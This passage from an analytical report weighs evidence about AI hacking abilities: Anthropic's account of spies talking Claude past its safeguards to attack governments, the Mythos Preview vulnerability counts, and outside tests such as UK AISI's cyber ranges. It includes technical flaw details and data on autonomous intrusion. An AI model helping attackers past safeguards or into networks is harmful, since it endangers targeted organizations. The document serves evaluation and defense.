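Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt". Parts of it do read like a sales pitch. In it, Anthropic justifies continuing to release such models by calling Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and advises security teams to experiment with AI. The Stack also described an earlier case in which Anthropic oversold its models' security skills. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities, but a researcher, Sean Heelan, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented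 both the flaw and the fix. But advertising was probably not the November report's only purpose, since it also gave customers the unflattering news that spies had talked Claude past its safeguards and used it to break into governments.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. After Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the report, LeCun told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules which would burden their competitors.

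The report asks for more sharing of threat information and stronger safeguards. It does not mention open-source models or ask for any law. Anthropic used the case to argue for policy a month later, when Graham urged Congress to write government testing of AI models into law and to maintain America's advantage in advanced chips by restricting China's access. LeCun was therefore right to expect the report to serve a political purpose, but Graham did not ask for a ban on open models. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta had released open models that such a ban would have affected.

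### What others have confirmed since

Many later accounts of the campaign draw on information from Anthropic. Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security relied on its report when they asked the company to testify, although the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the more modest description "partially autonomous". The defense contractor Booz Allen also drew on the report. Graham's testimony, given under oath, added some detail but also came from Anthropic. In his written statement for the same hearing, Michael Coates, an investor in security firms, placed the targets "across the United States". Anthropic's report doesn't include that claim, and Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

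The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that many security teams use, but the entry does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. It lists more than two dozen techniques, all citing a single reference that is evidently Anthropic's report, since the descriptions follow it closely. The opening summary cites a second reference but contains no fact about the campaign that Anthropic had not already published. MITRE sorted Anthropic's account into its own categories, which is useful to defenders. It was more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, describing the actor as "likely China nexus".

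*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, added new details. It says that GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and used 30 techniques, though dozens of less dangerous accounts used at least as many. GTG-1002 still received the highest possible risk score, 100, which the study attributes to the way the group had Claude link many stages of an attack together. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network. All three authors work for Anthropic, which also supplied the data and devised the score.

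In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One case, the Russian campaign, used a method of theft that Microsoft had independently described in July. But no victim, government agency or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed GTG-1002's break-ins, its link to China or Claude's share of the work.

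## Claude Mythos and the thousands of reported software flaws

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 described a past attack, but when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it made a claim about what a model could do. It supported the claim with flaws the model had found in widely used software, which outsiders can check more easily than a spying campaign. By early November, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and the company knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed.

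### A model held back from the public

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organizations. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released the model in stages over the year.

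Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers got hold of models this good. That makes sense only if Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models attackers could already use, and much of the dispute since has been about whether it was.

Anthropic describes the thousands of flaws in two ways in its announcement. In the introduction, it reports thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, "including some" in every major operating system and browser, which would be true even if most were in obscure programs. Further down, it calls them zero-days, "many of them critical", and says they are in every major operating system and browser and in other important software.

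### How 198 reviews became "thousands"

To search for flaws, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Finally, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting".

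Claude Mythos produced thousands of reports of software flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. By April, human contractors had reviewed 198 of them. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of those reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the unreviewed reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones, though they could not be certain of this.

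Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim rested on "just 198 manual reviews". But a random sample of that size would give the 89% a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The bigger problem is that the sample probably wasn't random. Anthropic's procedure was to send the contractors the most severe findings first, and agreement on those is weak evidence about the rest.

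On 22 May Anthropic reported the results of a larger check. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. About 9% were not valid, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. The reviewers confirmed the remaining 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202, which gave an estimate of nearly 3,900. "Thousands" was therefore still a reasonable estimate, but the model had overrated severity much more than the April sample suggested.

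Maintainers have been even more critical of Claude's severity ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know best how people use their code, though overworked volunteers may be tempted to rate problems lower.

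*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, makes a different complaint, that the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days. This is correct, but the card refers readers to Carlini and colleagues' post for the findings in real software.

### The 27-year-old flaw and the cost of finding it

Anthropic's leading example was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send and tell each other which ones have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, the bytes still missing. A specially made message could make it delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the one it had just deleted. The system would write to an invalid memory address and crash.

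This should be impossible, because the message would have to contain a number that is both below the start of the gap and above everything received so far. But OpenBSD compares these numbers by subtracting them, and the subtraction gives the wrong sign if they are about two billion apart, which never happens in genuine traffic. OpenBSD checked the end of the range in the message but not the start, so an attacker could set the start to any number.

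The mistake had survived 27 years of expert review, so finding it was impressive. But it only lets an attacker crash the machine, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim that anyone could use it to take control.

Anthropic reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic warned that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. It did not say what a thousand runs of its previous model would have found in OpenBSD, or what a good human researcher would have found for the same money.

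The second showcased flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The announcement stresses that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. It omits Carlini and colleagues' own assessment that the flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

They did compare models with equal effort in another test. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest of five levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. On the highest level, where the attacker takes over what the program does next, the count went from zero to ten. So the new model was about twice as good at causing simple crashes, while its lead in gaining control was larger but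 involved only a few cases. This is similar to Epoch AI's verdict that the advance was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. (Tom's Hardware turned the 7,000 entry points into 7,000 separate pieces of software, which made ten successes look like a worse result than it was.)

### What the 181 Firefox exploits were

The most quoted comparison comes from the test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws used in the test, built a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview built one 181 times.

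In the test, according to Anthropic's system card, the model received crashes sorted into 50 categories and made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all. To succeed fully, it had to copy a secret file, which JavaScript by itself can't do. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts, the figure CSIS quoted, and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%.

Anthropic found that nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the attempt had started from. When the company removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's transcription of the system card's charts. That would be 11 successes in 250 attempts. The share of attempts that gained at least partial control hardly changed, at 84.0% before and 85.2% after, so the model could usually get partway with the harder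 flaws but rarely finished.

Calling 4.4% the real success rate would be unfair, because an attacker needs only one good flaw. Mythos Preview could pick the best two flaws from a large set and exploit them almost every time, a useful skill that Opus 4.6 lacked. But "181 against 2" suggests that Mythos Preview produced 90 times as many exploits, whereas the system card lists four flaws that Mythos Preview could use for full control and one that Opus 4.6 could.

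The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need another exploit to get past the sandbox in a normal copy of Firefox. Carlini and colleagues disclose the omission in a footnote, but they write in the main text that all the exploits they discuss work on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". That is not true of the Firefox test, though they may have meant only the exploits in that part of the post.

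Gary Marcus's first objection in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* was the missing sandbox. Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry's claims, concluded that the demonstration was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. He was right about this test, but Carlini and colleagues also report a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. They could not publish it because the flaws were still unpatched. They also write that they "worked with" the model to make some of its browser exploits more severe, so readers can't tell how much of the work on the most alarming exploits the model did alone.

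The FreeBSD exploit is better evidence, because the flaw is public. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server that runs a certain file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit without help after the first request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. The researchers published step-by-step accounts of two of these exploits, one of which took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both exploits require a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. In a few other cases the model referred to previously published exploit instructions, so part of its success with old flaws may come from memory.

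### The critics' case

Security researcher Bruce Schneier made the most careful early criticism. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, he called the published examples "a highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. He noted that similar models catch nearly every real flaw but also report plausible but false ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview raised thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still need to sort through them.

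In April, Schneier asked a good question about the model's "unfiltered output", and Anthropic has since answered part of it. Reviewers judged about nine in ten of the reports they checked to be valid, but those reports had already passed the model's own final check, so the rate does not describe the unfiltered output. The filtered rate matters more to maintainers because they never see the reports that the model discards.

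Schneier also argued that the model probably works best on the kind of software it was trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems run more unusual code. Glasswing's published results come mostly from familiar software, so they don't establish whether the model does worse on unusual code.

Schneier's essay contains a mistake in Anthropic's favor. He wrote that Mythos Preview turned flaws "it found" in Firefox into "181 usable attacks", but Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, and the exploits would not have escaped a normal browser's sandbox.

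Schneier's later statements were stronger. In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, he said that smaller models were just as capable. On 8 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "is just not true". In the same post, he complained that Anthropic was releasing too little data, but a lack of data would also leave him unable to show that Mythos isn't better. The equal-effort test is evidence against his claim, although Anthropic ran it.

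Others saw ordinary progress, including Newport, who in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* called the model's gain on the CyberGym benchmark solid but incremental. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so the failure rate fell by about half. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger that flaw. It doesn't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws or builds exploits, the two abilities Anthropic mainly claimed.

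Marcus also thought the model was only incrementally better, and felt that "we were played". In his first reaction, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he had written that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic suggested, citing Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and security. He also quoted an unnamed security specialist who said it wasn't clear what role humans had played. Marcus and Schneier still gave Anthropic credit for holding the model back.

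### What AISLE gave the small models

Many skeptics relied on a test of small models by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Schneier, who reportedly advises the company, wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples.

AISLE gave eight models the relevant piece of code and hints about the kind of flaw to look for, rather than asking them to search a whole program. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, a simple buffer overflow. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another got partial credit. For that flaw, AISLE had even told the models to consider what happens when the numbers in the comparison wrap around, which is the step that makes the crash possible.

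An example with invented numbers shows why recognizing a flaw in a piece of code picked out in advance is so much easier than searching a whole program for it. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 pieces of code, one of which contains a flaw. A small model recognizes the flaw nine times out of ten, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces. If a tester shows it only the flawed piece, it will look 90% successful. When it has to go through the whole program, it will raise about 500 false alarms, and somebody will have to check them all to find the real flaw.

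AISLE responds that a good harness can narrow the search before the model looks at the code. It later reported using this approach to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model, but did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. The argument has some merit because Mythos Preview also had a harness, which divided the work by file. Still, the small models in the original test received a code fragment and a strong hint, while Mythos Preview had to work from a file without a hint.

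Semgrep, another security company, pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, at the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities without further hints. None found either flaw. This result supports Anthropic, but only weakly in the case of OpenBSD. Mythos Preview itself needed a search of about a thousand runs there, so a few failures by other models are not surprising.

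AISLE also asked its models only to explain how an exploit might work, not to build one, and acknowledged that building one might require a model like Mythos Preview. Its test therefore shows that the knowledge needed to recognize some of these flaws was already widely available, but not that attackers could have found or exploited the same flaws with a small model.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer library curl, expected a long list of flaws when someone scanned it with Mythos Preview, but he received five supposed vulnerabilities. Epoch AI calls four of them false alarms. Garrity classes three of those as mistakes and one as an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The fifth was a real vulnerability, which Stenberg rated low in severity. Other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg called the excitement about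 Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

The result is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview will find serious flaws wherever it looks. It also shows that Anthropic's figure of nine valid reports in ten does not apply everywhere. If that rate had held for curl, the chance of at least three false alarms among five reports would have been about 1%. A likely explanation is that curl has few flaws left. If a model raises the same number of false alarms in every program, a smaller share of its reports will be valid in programs with fewer flaws.

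But the comparison with earlier tools is unfair to Mythos Preview because, as Stenberg acknowledged, those tools had already removed the flaws that were easiest to find. A fair test would give several models the same old version of curl and the same budget. It is also unknown how many flaws remained. Mythos Preview found everything if there was only one, but it did badly if other tools go on to find twenty more in the same code.

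Heavy auditing can't fully explain why Mythos Preview found so few flaws in curl, since experts have also audited Firefox for decades and the model found many flaws there. But Firefox is far larger than curl and has many more functions that an attacker could try to abuse. The curl scan provides almost no evidence about the model's ability to build exploits, because it found so little to exploit.

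### Reports from the partners

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the opposite experience to Stenberg's. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla wrote that AI-written bug reports had been mostly "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier, but that the new ones were "very good". According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

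This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own counts, because Firefox's maintainers confirmed the flaws and fixed them. Mozilla's security notices for Firefox 150 credit only three numbered vulnerabilities to Claude, probably because Mozilla tends to group flaws it finds internally under shared numbers. The comparison between the two Claude models is less certain, because Mozilla also used other AI models in this work and may have searched harder the second time.

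Anthropic also reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, included more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release. It had been using models from more than one company and has not published how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

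According to Anthropic, its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May. This is the company's largest claim about serious flaws and the hardest to check, because it gives no full breakdown by partner and does not explain who rated the severity. If the model rated it, the open-source results suggest that reviewers would have lowered many of the ratings. Some partners also have an interest in the model's success, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to it through their cloud services.

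### Confirmed and repaired flaws by November

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of the work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
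| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws of every severity and findings by all Claude models, so they no longer cover Mythos Preview alone. The "valid" category is also broad. It includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

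As fixes appear, outsiders can check more of what Anthropic claimed in April. One published flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity. Carlini and colleagues had described another flaw, in an unnamed program for running virtual machines, that let someone inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory. The dashboard now lists a flaw that fits this description in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running virtual machines.

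Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings almost five months after the launch. It marked 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made him doubt Anthropic's figure that more than 90% were valid. But most of the 2,736 entries were still waiting for an outcome, and withdrawing a bad report may well take less time than repairing a real flaw. The withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's figure would predict, though that share could still grow. Garrity's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger, and he found no explanation for the difference.

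The number of fixes is low even allowing for the usual delay. Software companies generally give a maintainer 90 days before they publish a flaw, and in May Anthropic pointed out that this period had barely begun. By November it was long over for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, 967 of them would still be open as far as Anthropic knows. The company may have missed some fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them, and some of the reports were surely wrong. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May several had told Anthropic they could not keep up. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

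## What outside testers found

Most of the evidence for Mythos Preview's abilities came from Anthropic or from partners it had given the model to. Outside testers also need a developer's permission to try an unreleased model, but they choose their own tests. The most important of them is UK AISI, which sells nothing and tests competing companies' models on the same tasks.

### A complete attack on an undefended network

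UK AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four difficulty levels. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the top level, "expert". A year later, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. This is an average over repeated attempts, so the share of tasks the model can solve at least occasionally may be higher.

Each CTF task tests a single skill. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that imitates a company's network, tests whether a model can combine those skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out the entire attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

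The same improvement can look gradual when measured by steps completed (from 16 to 22) and sudden when measured by complete attacks (from none to three), because one failed step is enough to stop an attack. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of success at every step. With a 90% chance, it will complete all 32 steps in about 3% of its attempts; with a 96% chance, it will do so in about 27%. This may explain some of the disagreement between Anthropic and the critics who called Mythos Preview incremental.

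UK AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack an undefended network, with no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once it had access. The test showed a complete intrusion, which Anthropic's announcement had not, though against an easy target.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

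The model failed on UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so the test gave little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

### The newer version and GPT-5.5

In May, UK AISI reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that this was the version Anthropic's partners had received. CyberScoop also gives the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

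| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone could produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer version really was better.

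Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back to give defenders a head start. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones, a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, matched it with three complete attacks. This weakens the claim that no other model was comparable to Mythos Preview, at least for attacks on undefended networks.

UK AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured in expert working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

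UK AISI calls the estimates inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. The newest models had also solved nearly everything in the task set, which makes it difficult to measure how much further they could go.

### XBOW's test

XBOW sells AI hacking tools to companies that want to find their own weak points, so it benefits if customers believe AI is good at hacking. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview, and a team of ten experts tested the model. XBOW called the model "a major advance".

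XBOW's chart, as The Decoder describes it, scores models by odds, the number of flaws a model finds for each one it misses. Mythos Preview scores nearly 11, which means it finds about 92% of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 scores about 7.5, or about 88%. Earlier models scored between 2 and 5, or 67 to 83%. Mythos Preview was therefore clearly better than Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly better than GPT-5.5, although the odds make its lead look wide.

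XBOW also reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the program's source code. Mythos Preview found flaws in a protective barrier inside Chromium, the software the Chrome browser is based on. Earlier models had produced only false alarms there. These results support Anthropic's claim about finding flaws, which has less outside evidence than the claim about exploits.

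The model was less impressive when it could read the code but not try out the running program. Many flaws come from how a system is set up, or from how individually secure parts interact, and can't be found from the code alone. Even when a flaw was entirely in the code, the model did worse without access to the running system than without the code. XBOW also rated the model only "mediocre" at judging whether a command was safe to run, and described its answers as "technically right, practically wrong".

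Cost was the biggest qualification. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. After adjusting for estimated costs, XBOW found that Mythos Preview was not the best choice on its benchmarks, since GPT-5.5 with more time often did as well or better for less money. Mythos Preview may therefore be better per attempt but not per dollar. Outsiders can't check this in detail, because XBOW's benchmark is private and Epoch AI could not confirm more about it with the company.

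### How Epoch AI measured the jump

In June, Epoch AI tried to determine whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend by combining results from about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well AI builds exploits. Epoch AI assigned each model an ability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, choosing the values that best reproduced the known scores. A simple average would have been misleading because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models had been tested on all of them.

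In an invented example, models A and B score 80% and 90% on an easy test, and models B and C score 20% and 60% on a hard one. A and C have never taken the same test, but B has taken both. B outscored A and C outscored B, so the index ranks C above A. With more models and tests, the index can also estimate how large the differences are.

Some benchmarks contain tasks that nobody can solve, so the highest possible score is below 100%. ExploitGym uses 898 software flaws as tasks, and its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of them let an attacker take control as the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score and found that the exact cap made little difference as long as it was at least 50%.

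The best scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, reaching in April 2026 the level predicted for November. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for this lead. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

This is the best evidence that Anthropic was right about exploits. Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend even at the low end of the interval, which counts against critics who saw only ordinary progress. The Frontier Model Forum also denied a sudden jump, but its example was SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming. Researchers had correctly predicted a steady rise on that test, but progress in building exploits can speed up even while progress in programming stays steady.

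However, the index is less independent than it looks, because Epoch AI took many scores from the developers' own reports. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, a test on 405 programs that handle money on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and itself ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The benchmarks also count success differently, with some allowing one attempt and others up to 16.

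### Skill or spending

No benchmark of the same quality measures how well AI finds unknown flaws in source code. Epoch AI therefore used public records to count the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities of 21 notable organizations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

A rise like this could mean that the new model was better, that companies searched harder, or both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 and that companies normally spend $1 million a month, so they find 100 flaws. If they find 362 the next month, they might have spent the same $1 million on a model that finds 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar, or they might have spent $3.6 million on the old model, or more if the easiest flaws run out first.

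Spending almost certainly rose. Anthropic's partners had its usage credits, and OpenAI was also funding searches through its Daybreak program. All 21 organizations had access to Mythos Preview, so there is no comparison group that spent as much on other models. Without such a group, or figures for each company's spending, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the model's skill and how much from higher spending.

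Reports from partners have the same problem. Palo Alto Networks said the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it compared them with its usual testing, not with an older model on the same budget. Anthropic's equal-effort test of crashes avoids this problem.

A flaw may appear in the public record weeks or months after someone finds it, which adds to the uncertainty, so Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing. Some of the flaws recorded in April may also come from searches that began before Anthropic announced the model.

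Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could matter a great deal, since people have to check the reports. The advantage in judging severity looks less certain now that maintainers have rated many of Claude's findings as less severe than the model did.

### Networks that fight back

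The skeptics' strongest remaining argument was that nearly all of these tests took place on systems without defenders. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that the models work very well in labs and cyber ranges but are "not good at all" in actively defended networks.

Antani's main evidence was a Horizon3 study of decoys. Defenders can leave a fake password file or fake login details where an intruder is likely to look. Employees have no reason to use them, so an alarm goes off when someone does. According to Antani, AI attackers fell for the decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human hackers. When defenders chose the locations carefully, the figure for AI rose to between 95 and 100%.

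Horizon3, which sponsored the interview, sells an AI-driven attack tool that companies use to test their own networks. It presumably gains if customers think a general-purpose model can't do the same job. When Antani gave the figures, he did not say how many attacks or people the study included, which models it tested, or what instructions the models were given. The instructions matter because a model may not try to avoid a trap if nobody has told it to stay hidden.

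It also isn't clear whether the percentages refer to single decoys or whole attacks. The difference matters if, as Antani said, the models tend to "look at everything". If the figures refer to whole attacks, an AI could be as careful as a human with each file and still set off an alarm in 92% of attacks, just by opening about five and a half times as many files.

Decoys may be useful whatever the reason, because the defender still gets an alarm. That alarm helps only if someone reacts to it in time. The reason does affect how long decoys will stay useful. Antani said that in 90% of cases the models noted that the file might be a trap, and that they usually opened it anyway. If so, they could already recognize most decoys, and attackers might be able to fix the problem with better instructions.

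Antani said there was a "legitimate step up in capability" in how quickly attackers can now work out what a security update fixes and attack customers who haven't installed it. But he objected to the idea that a model could empty bank accounts at the push of a button.

A test of a newer model gives his argument some support. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model from September 2026 scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It barely improved at evading detection, scoring 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular considered the new model a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

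### Zero Energy

In April, UK AISI said it would build ranges with better defenses. On 1 December 2026 it published the results for one of them in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker, although they had planted one in The Last Ones.

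UK AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target.

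The models started with access to the network but no login details. Without giving hints, UK AISI told them to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research network's Windows computers.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
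| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In November, UK AISI tested a near-final version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 at OpenAI's public prices. A typical run took almost three times as long. An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

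UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. It also reported behavior it had not seen on earlier ranges: the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is good evidence that they were doing more than following familiar steps.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all twelve about 28% of the time. More importantly, every run used the same network, Zero Energy. The results show that the model can reliably break into that network, but not how many others of similar quality it could break into.

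### Where the test was easier or harder than a real attack

UK AISI published a long list of caveats. Most made the attack easier, but some probably made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| No human security team, and no person or AI responding to incidents | Easier |
| A router fault let the models reach internal systems from the start | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off, because it did not work well in the simulation | Easier |
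| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off | Easier than with the public version |
| The goal was narrow, a single administrator's password | Easier than stealing data or causing damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services | Unclear |
| No real users and no leftover old systems | Probably harder, since both can give attackers openings |
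| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
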